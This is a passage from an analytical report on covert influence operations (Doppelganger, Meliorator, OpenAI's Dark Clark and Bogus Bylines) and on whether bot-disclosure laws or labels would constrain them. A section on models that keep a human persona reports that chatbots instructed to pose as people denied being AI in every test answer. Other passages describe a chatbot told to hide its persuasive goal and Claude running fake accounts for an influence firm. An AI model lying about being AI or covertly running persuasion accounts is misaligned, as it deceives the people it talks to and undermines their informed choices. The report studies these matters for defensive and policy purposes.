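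Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published on August 27, gives the total number of networks only as "hundreds". It traces them to 81 countries and counts 53 from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China. At the end of 2022, the highest counts were 34 from Russia, 29 from Iran and 13 from Mexico. The Mexican networks mostly targeted local audiences, and many had links to marketing firms. One network supported two rival candidates for the same office.

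The *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, an independent website, lists 214 operations from 71 Meta reports published between April 2018 and the end of 2025. The list must be incomplete, because Meta had already counted more than 200 operations three years earlier, and the site's 36 Russian operations barely exceed the 34 that Meta had reported by 2022. The site is more useful for advertising spending, with figures for 156 operations that together spent more than $22.7 million. Operations from the United States spent the most, at $5.2 million, followed by Ukraine at $4.75 million. Russia came eighth with just under $1 million. The largest single spender was CLS Strategies, an American public relations firm that spent about $3.6 million on a campaign about Latin American politics before Meta banned it.

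A court could reach a firm like CLS Strategies far more easily than one in Moscow, so a disclosure law could constrain operations run by such firms. But a rule requiring the firm to name its client would suit this case better than a bot label, since nothing in the spending figures indicates that software ran the accounts. The dashboard doesn't show whether software ran them either. It sorts the operations' tactics and themes into 13 categories, from impersonating news media to organizing events, and none covers automation.

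### Eight operations compared

The table below lists eight networks from five different years. The figures for the older ones come from Asharq Al-Awsat's *Facebook Says it Dismantles Disinformation Network Tied to Iran's State Media*, The Record's *Meta takes down hundreds of fake accounts linked to China and Russia* and The Verge Today's *Facebook china disinformation campaign transparency report*. The rest come from Meta's two 2026 reports. Meta describes automation in words but doesn't give the share of posts that software produced. The last column applies California's 2018 definition of a bot, which covers only accounts that are wholly or almost wholly automated.

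| Network and year of removal | Accounts | Human and automated work | Use of AI | Audience | A bot in California? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, state media, 2020 | More than 500 | Posed as independent media and charities; no split given | Unspecified | Aimed at 18 countries | Unclear |
| Russia, Doppelganger, 2022 | More than 1,600, plus 703 Pages | Staff and bots; no split given | Unspecified | Just over 4,000 followers, real and fake | Unclear |
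| China, Spamouflage, 2023 | 7,719, plus 954 Pages | Similar posts on many platforms; no split given | Unspecified | Followers mostly fake | Unclear |
| Iran, aimed at Azerbaijan, 2025 | 727 (367 Facebook, 360 Instagram) | Detailed personas; no automation described | None described | 4,000 followers on Facebook, 34,000 on Instagram | Probably not |
| Pakistan, military, 2025 | 37 | Staff with AI tools | Finding targets, writing posts and comments, making videos | 64,000 on Facebook, 5,000 on Instagram | Only if AI-written text counts |
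| Israel, firm for hire, 2026 | 1,259 | Automated commenters supporting the main accounts | Writing comments in bulk | 32,500 on Facebook, 248,000 on Instagram | Yes, for the commenters |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria, 2026 | 88 | One group showed signs of scripting | Writing news articles | About 500 on Instagram | Perhaps, for the scripted group |
| Russia, fake think tank, 2026 | 15 | Invented analysts; no automation described | Photos, videos, biographies and articles | About 200 on each | Probably not |

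The Israeli network is the only clear case. Its main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organizations and political activists. The operators surrounded them with clusters of fake accounts that used a commercial AI service to produce relevant comments automatically. Meta doesn't say how many of the 1,259 accounts were commenters. The comments were meant to make the main accounts look busy so that the platform would show them to more people. Labeling the commenters would therefore do little unless the platform also stopped counting their comments.

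California's law would have covered little of this network's activity anyway. The network's targets were mostly in Europe, Africa, Australia and Iran, and the only American campaign that Meta describes used a small cluster of bots to target New York City's mayoral race. European law was more relevant, since the network attacked candidates before France's 2026 municipal elections, but Article 50 of the AI Act did not yet apply. Meta thinks the operation was probably working for several clients, so it may have been run by a company that a regulator could fine, if the regulator could identify it.

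The Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan had been active since 2022. Its fake profiles listed relationship statuses, degrees and specific professions. Some claimed to live in Moscow and wrote in Russian, like many real members of the Azerbaijani diaspora there. The network also tried to insert its arguments into comments on BBC and Radio Liberty posts. Meta attributed the network to Azerbaijanis in Iran and Germany. Germany's media authorities could presumably reach people living there, but the treaty's labeling duty covers only automated posts, and Meta did not mention any.

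Pakistan's network resembles the invented office in the port campaign. Its personas posed as journalists and activists from Balochistan, a province with a separatist movement, and praised the central government. The operators used AI tools to pick out targets, write fluent English and Urdu, and produce realistic video interviews with reporters who didn't exist. Meta's description suggests that staff then posted the material. It is unclear whether these accounts would be bots under California's statute, which leaves open whether the writing or the publishing counts.

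The number of accounts in a network is a poor guide to its audience. A network run from France and Spain, probably by freelancers working for Russians, had 14 accounts and 24 Pages when Meta removed it in 2026, but about 184,200 accounts followed the Pages. It had spent around $21,400 on advertisements. Another Iranian network, whose 35 accounts posed as American students, activists and designers, had about 79,400 Instagram followers. The 727 accounts aimed at Azerbaijan had fewer than half as many followers. Follower counts are unreliable too, because operators can buy fake followers, as the Chinese network appears to have done.

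Meta's August report gives account numbers for twelve networks, totaling 1,713 accounts. The Israeli network had almost three-quarters of them. The other eleven averaged about 41 accounts each, few enough for a small staff to run by hand. Meta (2026) acted against 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, most of them unrelated to influence operations. An automation rule might help a platform with those accounts, but it does much less against a dozen people who each run three or four invented identities.

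### How the operations use AI

AI first appeared in these reports in profile pictures. From 2019 onward, a growing number of networks used software to create faces of people who don't exist, which investigators can't trace with a reverse image search. According to Nimmo and Agranovich, more than two-thirds of the networks Meta removed in 2022 probably had such faces. They said the faces didn't help the accounts evade Meta, because its investigators look at behavior. Quartz (2024) reported that in the first quarter of 2024 Meta removed six operations that used AI-generated content, many before they had built a real audience.

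Meta said that by August 2026 it could identify "some form" of generative AI in every influence network it reported, a marked change from a year earlier. The claim is hard to check because Meta doesn't say what the AI did in several of the networks, including the one in France and Spain. The phrase also covers everything from one generated portrait to the Israeli commenting system, so the 100 percent figure gives very little indication of how automated these operations are.

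Meta describes three developments but gives few numbers. One is that operators now use AI for every part of a persona. The Russian think tank, the "International Burke Institute", claimed to be in Israel and published an index that supposedly measured how independent countries were. Its analysts and journalists had AI-generated faces and appeared in videos speaking to the camera. The operators also placed research papers by invented authors on real academic websites. They spent about $6,400 on advertising but reached at most a few hundred followers on Facebook and Instagram.

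Meta says it also removed several networks that were experimenting with automating the whole process, from generating a text to posting it, but it describes only the Israeli one in any detail. It found that both state-linked operations and firms for hire were using AI-generated video. In the same report, Meta says that attackers of all kinds have yet to make extensive use of AI agents.

Labeling laws written for automated accounts will matter more if operators replace their staff with agents. In these reports, operators mostly use AI for work that designers, translators or copywriters used to do. The strictly automated accounts are the lowest-quality ones, used to inflate numbers. Human operators tend to give more attention to the personas meant to persuade, though that could change quickly as agents improve.

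Meta found all these networks through behavior, technical traces and connections between accounts, and concludes that its detection still works. Its account of how it found them is reasonable, but that account can't show how many operations AI has helped to stay hidden, because a network that behaved convincingly enough to avoid detection would not be in the report.

### Doppelganger

Doppelganger is the best test of how an operator reacts to pressure, because governments and platforms have tried to stop it for four years. It is named for its copies of real news websites. *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From China and Russia* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022) described more than 60 sites that carried articles about the war in Ukraine for readers in Germany, France, Italy, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Meta removed the accounts and Pages that promoted them. That December, Meta (2022)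 linked the operation to two Russian companies, the IT firm Structura and the Social Design Agency, a marketing and political consulting firm.

According to Nordot, the European Union sanctioned the two firms in 2023, and the US Treasury did so in 2024. The United Kingdom has also sanctioned the Social Design Agency, and the US Department of Justice seized some of the operation's web domains.

Meanwhile, Meta blocked the fake news sites on its own platforms. The operators switched to links that redirected through other addresses, often with long, unrelated strings of characters. These links looked suspicious and drew fewer clicks, according to CyberScoop. According to Meta's *Q1 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2024), on Facebook and Instagram the operation had largely stopped linking to copied sites, commenting on other people's posts and inventing brands, but it continued to do all three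 elsewhere online.

The operation had started with imitation newspapers, but by late 2024 it had been reduced on Meta's platforms mainly to advertisements, each a picture with a few words on it and no link. Meta calls the campaign "memes to nowhere". It built no following, and Meta says its systems usually blocked the ads before anyone saw them.

The ads stopped suddenly in late January 2026, and Meta doesn't explain why. They returned in March, targeting Hungary ahead of its election and attacking the opposition Tisza party. In late May they targeted France and Germany again, but no longer Israel.

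While the ads continued, the same organizations started smaller campaigns with different methods. One campaign, linked to the Social Design Agency, used 14 accounts and 7 Pages to promote invented outlets such as "Pulse Media UA". It again sent readers through chains of redirecting links, so two methods that Meta had listed as abandoned in 2024 had returned in some form. About 1,300 accounts followed its Pages.

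ANO Dialog, an organization that Moscow's city government founded in 2019, ran two more. One, with 38 accounts and about 20,000 followers, supported a pro-Russian billionaire's party before Armenia's June 2026 elections. It also addressed Armenians abroad, through personas such as "Ani, 25", who supposedly divided her time between Berlin and Yerevan. The other, with 83 accounts, invented a research institute that asked Moldovans leading questions and then advertised the answers as statistics. In the United States, it surveyed people about whether they liked Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy, and promoted him partly by advertising genuine Reuters and Politico articles, a tactic that bot labels would do little to limit.

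In its August report, Meta says that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". It credits its defenses with forcing the operators to change and lowering the quality of their work. The timing is consistent with that, but the sanctions, domain seizures, press investigations and removals overlapped, so nobody can separate their effects. In 2024, Meta's staff gave some credit to scrutiny from governments and researchers.

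Pressure on one platform also does little to limit an operation on another. In October 2026 the security firm Alethea found the operation on X. Its report *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes more than 50 personas, mostly posing as Israeli or French women, that posted in three waves between October 7 and 9. More than 1,000 other accounts then quoted those posts under popular conversations about politics, celebrities and sport, adding no text so that keyword searches would miss them. These accounts produced about 80 quote-posts a minute and at least 150,000 in all. Many of the original posts led readers to imitations of the Israeli site Walla! and the French publications *Le Parisien* and *Le Point*. The operators had registered the domains for these imitations in May 2025 and kept them in reserve for 17 months.

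These amplifying accounts fit a labeling law better than anything in the table. They posted on a shared schedule and appear to have been fully automated. Their handles combined common first names with American surnames, and the articles they spread were forged. Alethea thinks one target was the US midterm elections. A California prosecutor might be able to prove every element of SB 1001. At $2,500 for each quote-post, the penalty could reach $375 million, but the prosecutor would have to collect it from Russian firms that the United States has already sanctioned.

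X's suspensions removed most of the posts within days, leaving only about 38,000 of the 150,000 visible by October 10. But every amplifying account that Alethea sampled was created within the same eight and a half hours on October 5, so the operators can't have invested much in them. Ready-made accounts are also plentiful. Meta's August report describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts from Pakistan that someone had probably stockpiled for later use, when their age would make them look more trustworthy. Meta doesn't connect them to any influence operation, but the network in France and Spain seems to have bought some of its profiles from account farms.

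The posts on X attracted little genuine engagement, but the Social Design Agency has kept its client, and its internal files may explain why. *Putin’s “Doppelgängers”* (Lyndell, 2026) uses hacked correspondence between the agency and the Russian Presidential Administration to describe a team of hundreds, including Foreign Ministry staff, designers and political strategists, who use bots and AI alongside their own work. Lyndell concludes that the team has had more failures than successes. But the agency kept a folder of press coverage for the Presidential Administration, which included efforts to debunk its stories alongside the stories' successes. If the client accepts a debunking as proof of impact, public exposure may even help the agency keep its contract.

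One story in that folder accused associates of Ukraine's president of buying yachts. A Russian newspaper and a fake American news site published it in 2023, and within weeks JD Vance, then a senator, and other Republican politicians were repeating it. The people who spread it furthest were real and used their own names, so no rule about automated accounts applies to them.

The agency's newer plans rely even less on accounts. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) examines 73 leaked files, the latest from April 2026. The files describe "Project 2026", a plan to build Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks so that search engines and AI chatbots would pick up the agency's version of events. Readers would then get the message from an honestly labeled chatbot, which would not detect that a Russian contractor had written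 its source.

### What the reports leave out

The reports cover only networks that Meta found, so, as with the Reddit experiment, they can't show how many operators a rule deterred or how many went unnoticed. Networks that share devices, connections or advertising accounts also leave far more traces for Meta to follow than a few careful people working separately. The reports may therefore understate the share of skilled, hand-run operations, against which a bot label has the least effect.

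Meta is also reporting on itself, so it has an incentive to describe networks as caught early and with few followers, and no incentive to disclose one that ran for years. It does report some failures, including the network aimed at Azerbaijan, which lasted about three years. Nobody outside the company can check its statement that Doppelganger's ads are usually blocked before anyone sees them. Meta also publishes technical details of the networks and lets approved researchers study the removed posts in an archive. The archive helps them check what Meta says about a network but doesn't help them find networks that Meta missed.

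Other platforms don't always act on what Meta publishes. By February 2024, X had taken down only a few of the accounts on its platform that Meta had named in November 2023, according to Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms*.

The reports have also become less frequent. Meta's index lists 18 for 2020, when the company published at least monthly for most of the year, and three for 2025. Meta then moved to two a year and widened them to include fraud, drug cartels and terrorism. The March 2026 report says Meta still aims to cover every influence network it removes, so the main drawback is delay. In October 2024 Meta published a separate notice about a network in Moldova. In 2026, before Hungary's election, it removed two Russian campaigns aimed at Hungarian voters. Its index listed no separate notice about them in mid-May, and Meta did not publish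 the full account until the end of August.

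## Operations built on AI: the Meliorator bot farm and OpenAI's reports

In the operations Meta reports, people run the accounts and software mostly inflates their apparent audience. The Russian bot farm that the US Justice Department disrupted in July 2024 was much more automated. Its software, called Meliorator, invented personas, registered accounts for them on X and ran the accounts. Bot labeling laws should fit this operation at least as well as any other covert influence operation.

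The project began at RT, the Russian state news organization, whose leadership wanted ways to spread its material beyond television. According to the Justice Department, RT's deputy editor-in-chief led the development, and the developers began buying infrastructure in April 2022. In early 2023 an officer of the FSB, the Russian security service, set up a "private intelligence organization" with the Kremlin's approval and money. Its members included RT employees, and several of them had access to the bot farm.

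### How Meliorator created and ran personas

The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory issued with American, Dutch and Canadian partners, describes the software's control panel, which had one tab for "souls", the false identities, and another for "thoughts", the actions those identities could carry out. After the operator picked a type of persona, the software filled in the location, political views and life story and registered the account. A "thought" could make one persona or a whole group like, share, repost or comment on other people's posts.

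Personas with a full profile, including an AI-generated photo and a line about their politics, did most of the posting. Others had little more than a username and were used to like existing posts. For the most convincing personas, the operators avoided AI-generated material and used data from a web crawler. These accounts built up activity and followers, then repeated disinformation from bots and other users.

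The developers also prepared for X's defenses. The software gave each persona an internet address that matched its supposed home. When X emailed a code to verify a new account, the message went to the operators' own server, and the software read the code and sent it back. The personas mostly followed accounts with more than 100,000 followers, which made the personas less conspicuous. They could answer direct messages but generally avoided it, because a conversation requires replies in real time. Few readers would therefore have had the chance to ask a persona whether it was a bot.

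As of June 2024, Meliorator worked only on X, though its code mentioned Facebook and Instagram. The results were modest. An account under the name "Ricardo Abbott" of Minneapolis posted a video of Vladimir Putin describing parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as gifts from the Russian forces of the Second World War. According to Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They've Unraveled A Russian Bot Network*, the account had 23 followers, and the FBI gave no audience figures for the other accounts.

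### The laws that investigators used

The investigation started with a tip from another US government agency, not with anyone noticing that the accounts behaved like software. X gave the FBI the email addresses behind the suspect accounts, many of which used unfamiliar domains. Someone using a false name had bought the domains from a company in Arizona. According to Talking Points Memo, the FBI traced a Google account linked to the domains through a series of recovery addresses to the phone number of one of the RT employees who had worked on the bot farm.

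The government searched 968 X accounts and seized two domains, mlrtr.com and otanmail.com. Two court warrants of June 27, 2024 ordered the registrar Namecheap to redirect the domains to FBI-controlled servers, CyberScoop reported. X had already suspended many of the accounts, and it voluntarily suspended the rest for breaking its terms of service. The announcement included no arrests.

The Justice Department said the FSB had violated the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most American sanctions, by using domains from a US provider. It also relied on money laundering law because the operators had sent money into the United States to promote an unlawful activity, according to the affidavit quoted by Courthouse News. Neither law concerns automation. An FSB officer who used the same domains to run ten accounts by hand would have broken both, while an American company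 that ran Meliorator to promote its own politics would probably have broken neither.

No bot disclosure law played a part. The United States had no general federal one, and federal prosecutors don't enforce California's SB 1001. California prosecutors would also have had trouble applying it. The accounts were plainly bots that hid what they were, but a violation also requires deception about the content of a message in order to make a sale or influence a vote. A video of Putin's speech accurately shows what he said. Only one of the posts that the Justice Department describes had any link to an election. It was a reply to a candidate for federal office, and it contained a video defending the invasion of Ukraine.

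Germany's treaty fits better because it covers automated posts on any subject from accounts that look human, and the FBI lists Germany among the countries the operators targeted. But to enforce it, German authorities would have had to find the accounts and then collect a fine from the FSB.

The FBI and its partners suggested that platforms consider checking that a human being creates and operates each account, similar to the identity checks banks carry out. They didn't ask platforms to label bots either. A dishonest operator can ignore a labeling rule, but would have to find a way past an identity check.

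### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

OpenAI's October 2026 report on Russian and Iranian operations describes almost the opposite approach. OpenAI named the Russian operation "Dark Clark" after "Mia Clark", the persona its operators used to run their Social Research Center in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them using its models to produce campaign material. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) notes that the operators' reports discussed pay scales, hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to conclude that the Russians probably controlled the center.

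Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that the center published more than 60 articles. Its researchers appear to have worked in good faith, so a reader who checked an article would often have found a real person behind it and no factual errors.

Separately, the operators used ChatGPT to help create fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings, Antoniuk reported. In one clip, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. Another, which circulated during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, purported to be an employee of the state water company warning that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it.

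The operators claimed to have emailed schools in Peru from an address that imitated Lima's education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament had commented on the affair. It is less certain that the schools held the events, because that claim rests on the operators' reports to their superior. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators also took credit for things they had nothing to do with.

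The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", used ChatGPT to polish articles and write pitches to editors. Seven invented journalists published almost 100 articles in fifteen months. That is about one each per month, a normal pace for a freelance writer, so anyone looking for the speed and repetition of software would have missed them. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which received few likes, views or replies.

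OpenAI rates reach on the Breakout Scale, devised by Ben Nimmo, who co-wrote some of Meta's takedown reports before moving to OpenAI. The scale runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a message travels beyond an operation's own accounts. OpenAI gave the Iranian articles a 4, the Iranian comments a 2 and Dark Clark a 5, the highest rating in any of its reports. The scale doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. One outlet that ran the Iranian articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but CyberScoop reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. People who saw the denials that helped establish Dark Clark's reach were also told that the stories were false.

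Even so, the difference between articles and comments fits a wider pattern. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and those that placed material in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for example, describes two China-linked campaigns in which fake accounts posed as Americans and tried to exploit worries about data centers and energy prices. The campaigns showed no sign of reaching a meaningful audience and rated 1 and 2. OpenAI builds data centers and had a reason to present its critics as foreign agents, but CyberScoop points out that it didn't claim foreign propaganda was driving American opposition.

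### What a bot label would have covered

The table divides the two October operations into their main parts.

| Part of the operation | Who or what produced it | Result | Would a bot label apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research center's articles | Mostly local researchers | More than 60 articles | No |
| Fake audio and leaked documents | Operators, with help from ChatGPT | Fact-checks and official denials | No, but a content label could |
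| Emails to Peruvian schools | Operators using a false address | Press stories in Peru and Poland | No sign of automation |
| Articles by invented journalists | Operators, with editing by ChatGPT | Almost 100 articles, rated 4 | No |
| Iranian social media comments | ChatGPT | Little engagement, rated 2 | Only if software also posted them |

A bot label could apply only to the comments, which were the least successful part of the operation. Even that is doubtful, because the published accounts show that ChatGPT wrote the comments but not that software posted them. Labeling the articles as AI-assisted would have been accurate but not very useful, since many honest journalists use software to edit their English. Editors and readers needed to know that "Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly an American freelancer, didn't exist.

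According to The Straits Times, X's public information on the Hoskins account showed that it connected through an Android app for West Asia, and Instagram's showed that the account was based in Iran. A suspicious editor could have found this in a minute, but such checks only work against careless operators. Meliorator's developers had already automated the choice of a plausible internet address for each persona.

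### When a model runs the accounts

OpenAI's reports have described the same division of labor since the first one in May 2024. Michigan Public (2024) reported that none of the operations in that report relied on AI-generated content alone, and Nimmo said that AI hadn't solved the operators' main problem, getting their material in front of people in a credible way.

The main exception came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In April 2025 it described an "influence-as-a-service" business that used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for several clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should comment, like or share, based on its persona's politics. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of genuine users. Anthropic found that no post had gone viral, but the business seemed to want steady contact with people more than viral posts.

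These accounts were much closer to bots in the legal sense than the Iranian journalists were, because software both wrote the messages and decided what to do with them. The same was true of the automated commenters that Meta found in the Israeli network. Both cases involved firms for hire, which are easier to sue than an intelligence service. But a regulator would need the firm's name, and Anthropic didn't publish it.

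### The AI provider as a control point

An AI provider can see operators' prompts, which a social media platform can't. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described what the company had seen of the International Burke Institute, the fake think tank that Meta also reported. OpenAI's investigation began with some AI-generated social media posts and expanded from there. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove any sign of Russian from the English text. One operator repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of Telegram channels, including one that posed as an American news outlet.

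The think tank had only about 200 followers on Facebook, while the related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 each. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the think tank's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. One, about migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. OpenAI's models hadn't written the website's articles, so labeling AI-written posts would not have informed readers about them, but those posts led OpenAI's investigators to the articles.

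OpenAI can ban an account for running a covert operation without having its own disclosure rule, and whether or not software posts the results. A provider's ban is therefore broader than a labeling duty. But a provider could also ban a think tank that merely looks suspicious, and the customer would have little way to find out what evidence the provider relied on.

A ChatGPT ban does little to disrupt an influence operation. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, yet the operators of both Dark Clark and the Burke Institute got in through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Banned operators also come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes "recidivist" activity by Storm-2035, an Iranian operation. An operation that loses its ChatGPT account can still keep a research center with trained staff or a Telegram channel with 20,000 followers.

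Operators can also change providers. OpenAI's October 2025 report linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier that year to the actor behind "A2Z", which OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI could make the connection because Anthropic had published its findings. Some operators use more than one provider at once. Lautman describes invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of Yevgeny Prigozhin's organization, was paying for both ChatGPT and Claude. Investigators haven't established whether those subscriptions were connected to Dark Clark, though Dark Clark's operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organization.

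An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has no provider to ban it. Nobody else sees the prompts, so an investigator would have no internal reports to read. Investigators already faced this problem with Meliorator. The FBI's advisory names an open-source tool called Faker as the source of Meliorator's invented photos and biographies, and mentions no commercial AI service that could have cut the operators off. The investigators had to target the email domains.

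The continuing use of ChatGPT suggests that many operators still prefer convenience to secrecy. But this evidence comes from the companies whose services they used, and an operation that switched permanently to an open-weight model in 2024 wouldn't appear in it.

### Models that keep a human persona

A provider could also build disclosure into the model, so that a bot would identify itself whatever its operator wanted. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested how well this worked in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of romance scams, in which criminals spend weeks gaining someone's affection before asking for an investment. For the study, they built a chat agent that posed as a person.

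In the main experiment, 22 participants exchanged messages for a week with two partners they believed were human, one of which was an AI. At the end, 46 percent agreed to the AI's request to install an app, compared with 18 percent for the human partner. One participant directly asked the AI partner whether it was using AI to answer. It claimed to be typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. The participants were few, came mostly from a university and were told to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so the percentages are a poor guide to how real targets would behave.

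The researchers then gave the agent's instructions to three leading models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. They tested each model with five prompts, ranging from "Are you a bot?" to a complaint that it was unethical to deceive people with AI, and repeated each prompt 20 times in separate conversations. The models did not disclose that they were AI in any of the 300 answers. With no disclosures in 100 attempts, a model's true disclosure rate is unlikely to be above about 3 percent. The result agrees with what Gausen and colleagues found when they ordered models not to disclose.

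The providers' filters didn't help either. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long conversations in the style of romance scams and ran them through moderation tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Meta's tool caught almost all the tax scams included for comparison, but no tool correctly identified a romance scam. The conversations were friendly and contained nothing objectionable, and much political influence material looks just as harmless. A post complaining about electricity bills is harmless by itself, and a filter that reads one message at a time can't detect that a foreign government ordered it.

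The researchers reported the problem to the companies in August 2025. All three models are now out of date, and web searches in December 2026 found no published test of their successors under the same kind of instruction, so it is unclear whether newer models behave the same way or the companies have fixed the problem. A regulator could find out cheaply by buying access and asking the questions again. The EU's Article 50 puts the duty to inform people on providers, so it is one of the few labeling requirements that an authority can check without first finding a covert operator.

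If providers did fix it, this would mainly help people in one-to-one conversations, such as the targets of romance scams, who can ask a question and get a prompt answer. An operator running political accounts has more ways around the fix. It can have staff or a simple program discard any reply that mentions being an AI, or avoid conversations altogether, as Meliorator did.

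## Experiments on what labels do to readers

Even if a law or a platform managed to label a covert account, the label would constrain the operation only if readers then believed the account less or avoided it. Researchers have tested this mostly with survey experiments, in which different people see the same text or image under different labels. Most of these experiments put the label on a message, a picture or a chatbot, and very few put it on a social media account, where a bot label would go.

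### Labels on written arguments

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, asked 1,601 Americans to read a 100-word policy argument about climate geoengineering, drug imports, salaries for college athletes or the liability of social media platforms. GPT-4o wrote the arguments, each with statistics and an expert quotation, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. One group was told that the text came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", another that a policy expert had written it, and a third was told nothing about the author. Everyone rated their agreement with the policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

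Agreement rose by 9.44 points with the AI label, 10.73 points with the human label and 9.35 points with no label. After adjusting for people's starting views, the researchers estimated that agreement rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The AI label could have reduced the argument's effect by up to about 1.7 points, which is less than a fifth, but it is very unlikely to have halved it. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the text was or whether they would share it.

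Readers did notice the label, since 94.6 percent of those who saw the AI label believed it. The label also gave many of them new information. In the group with no label, 39 percent thought a person had written the text, 31 percent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. People scrolling through political posts are probably in a similar position, so this result suggests that a label may not protect them.

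The experiment's design favored the AI-labeled messages in two ways, though. The label described the model as an expert, which no platform's bot label does, and the arguments rested on statistics and expert opinion, which can persuade readers regardless of who presents them. Gallegos and colleagues expect a label to reduce persuasion more when a text sounds personal, as many of the AI comments on r/changemyview did, but the experiment included no such messages.

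### A chatbot that discloses its instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested labels in live conversations. In the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's duty to inform people took effect, 1,500 UK adults each rated one of 60 policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot and rated the proposal again. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, was instructed to win support for the proposal with facts and evidence, and not to tell people that it was trying to persuade them.

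The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups and changed only what the survey page showed them. One group saw an ordinary chat window. Before chatting, the second group had to spend at least ten seconds on a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge and a statement that their conversation partner was a chatbot, not a person. A banner repeated this throughout the chat. The third group saw the same card with an added intent disclosure, which contained a warning that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", the position it would argue for and its instructions, including the order to conceal its goal.

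| What people saw | People | Average shift toward the proposal | Said afterwards that they had talked to an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 509 | 12.6 points | 98% |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 points | 99% |
| AI label and intent disclosure | 497 | 6.3 points | 99% |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test because an ordinary significance test can't show that the AI label did nothing. It can only fail to detect an effect, which happens easily in a small or noisy experiment. Before collecting data, they decided to treat a difference of less than 3.7 points in either direction as practically no difference. They then ran one test to rule out that the label had lowered persuasion by more than 3.7 points and another to rule out that it had raised persuasion by more than that. Passing both is the same as having a 90 percent confidence interval entirely between −3.7 and 3.7.

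The estimate was 0.06, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08. It is smaller than the half-point gap in the table because it adjusts for people's initial views. The margin of 3.7 points was generous, since a label that removed almost 30 percent of the chatbot's effect would have fallen within it. But the interval is much narrower than the margin, so a loss of more than about 2 points, or 16 percent, is unlikely.

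The last column of the table probably explains the result. Almost everyone in the unlabeled group knew they were talking to an AI, and 29.5 percent of them even remembered a label they had never seen, so the label told people what they already knew. Readers of a covert bot think it is a person, and the experiment had no group like that. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say their results don't show whether labels are useful in social media feeds, where people may not know who or what produced a post.

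The intent disclosure did tell people something new, and it reduced the estimated shift on all 60 proposals. People who saw it didn't end the conversation sooner or become noticeably angrier, but they argued more. About 15 percent wrote an explicit disagreement such as "not convinced", compared with about 7 percent in each of the other groups. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, which gives operators another reason not to disclose their intent voluntarily. The effect may be somewhat larger among people who took in the disclosure, because only 79 percent could recall it afterwards. People who were shown the chatbot's orders to persuade them still shifted by 6.3 points on average.

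The experiment doesn't show which part of the disclosure worked. It may have been the goal, the method or the admission that the chatbot was hiding something. Few operators would put that admission in a public notice. The effect may also fade once people have seen many such disclosures.

A harder problem is that the person who writes the disclosure may be dishonest. The government office in the port campaign could declare that its accounts exist "to inform voters about public spending". An operator could also pick a truthful explanation because readers will like it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on labels for AI content on social media, describes an experiment by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that intent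 disclosures would have to be binding and open to audit. An auditor would need to see the operator's instructions, which a covert operator will not hand over.

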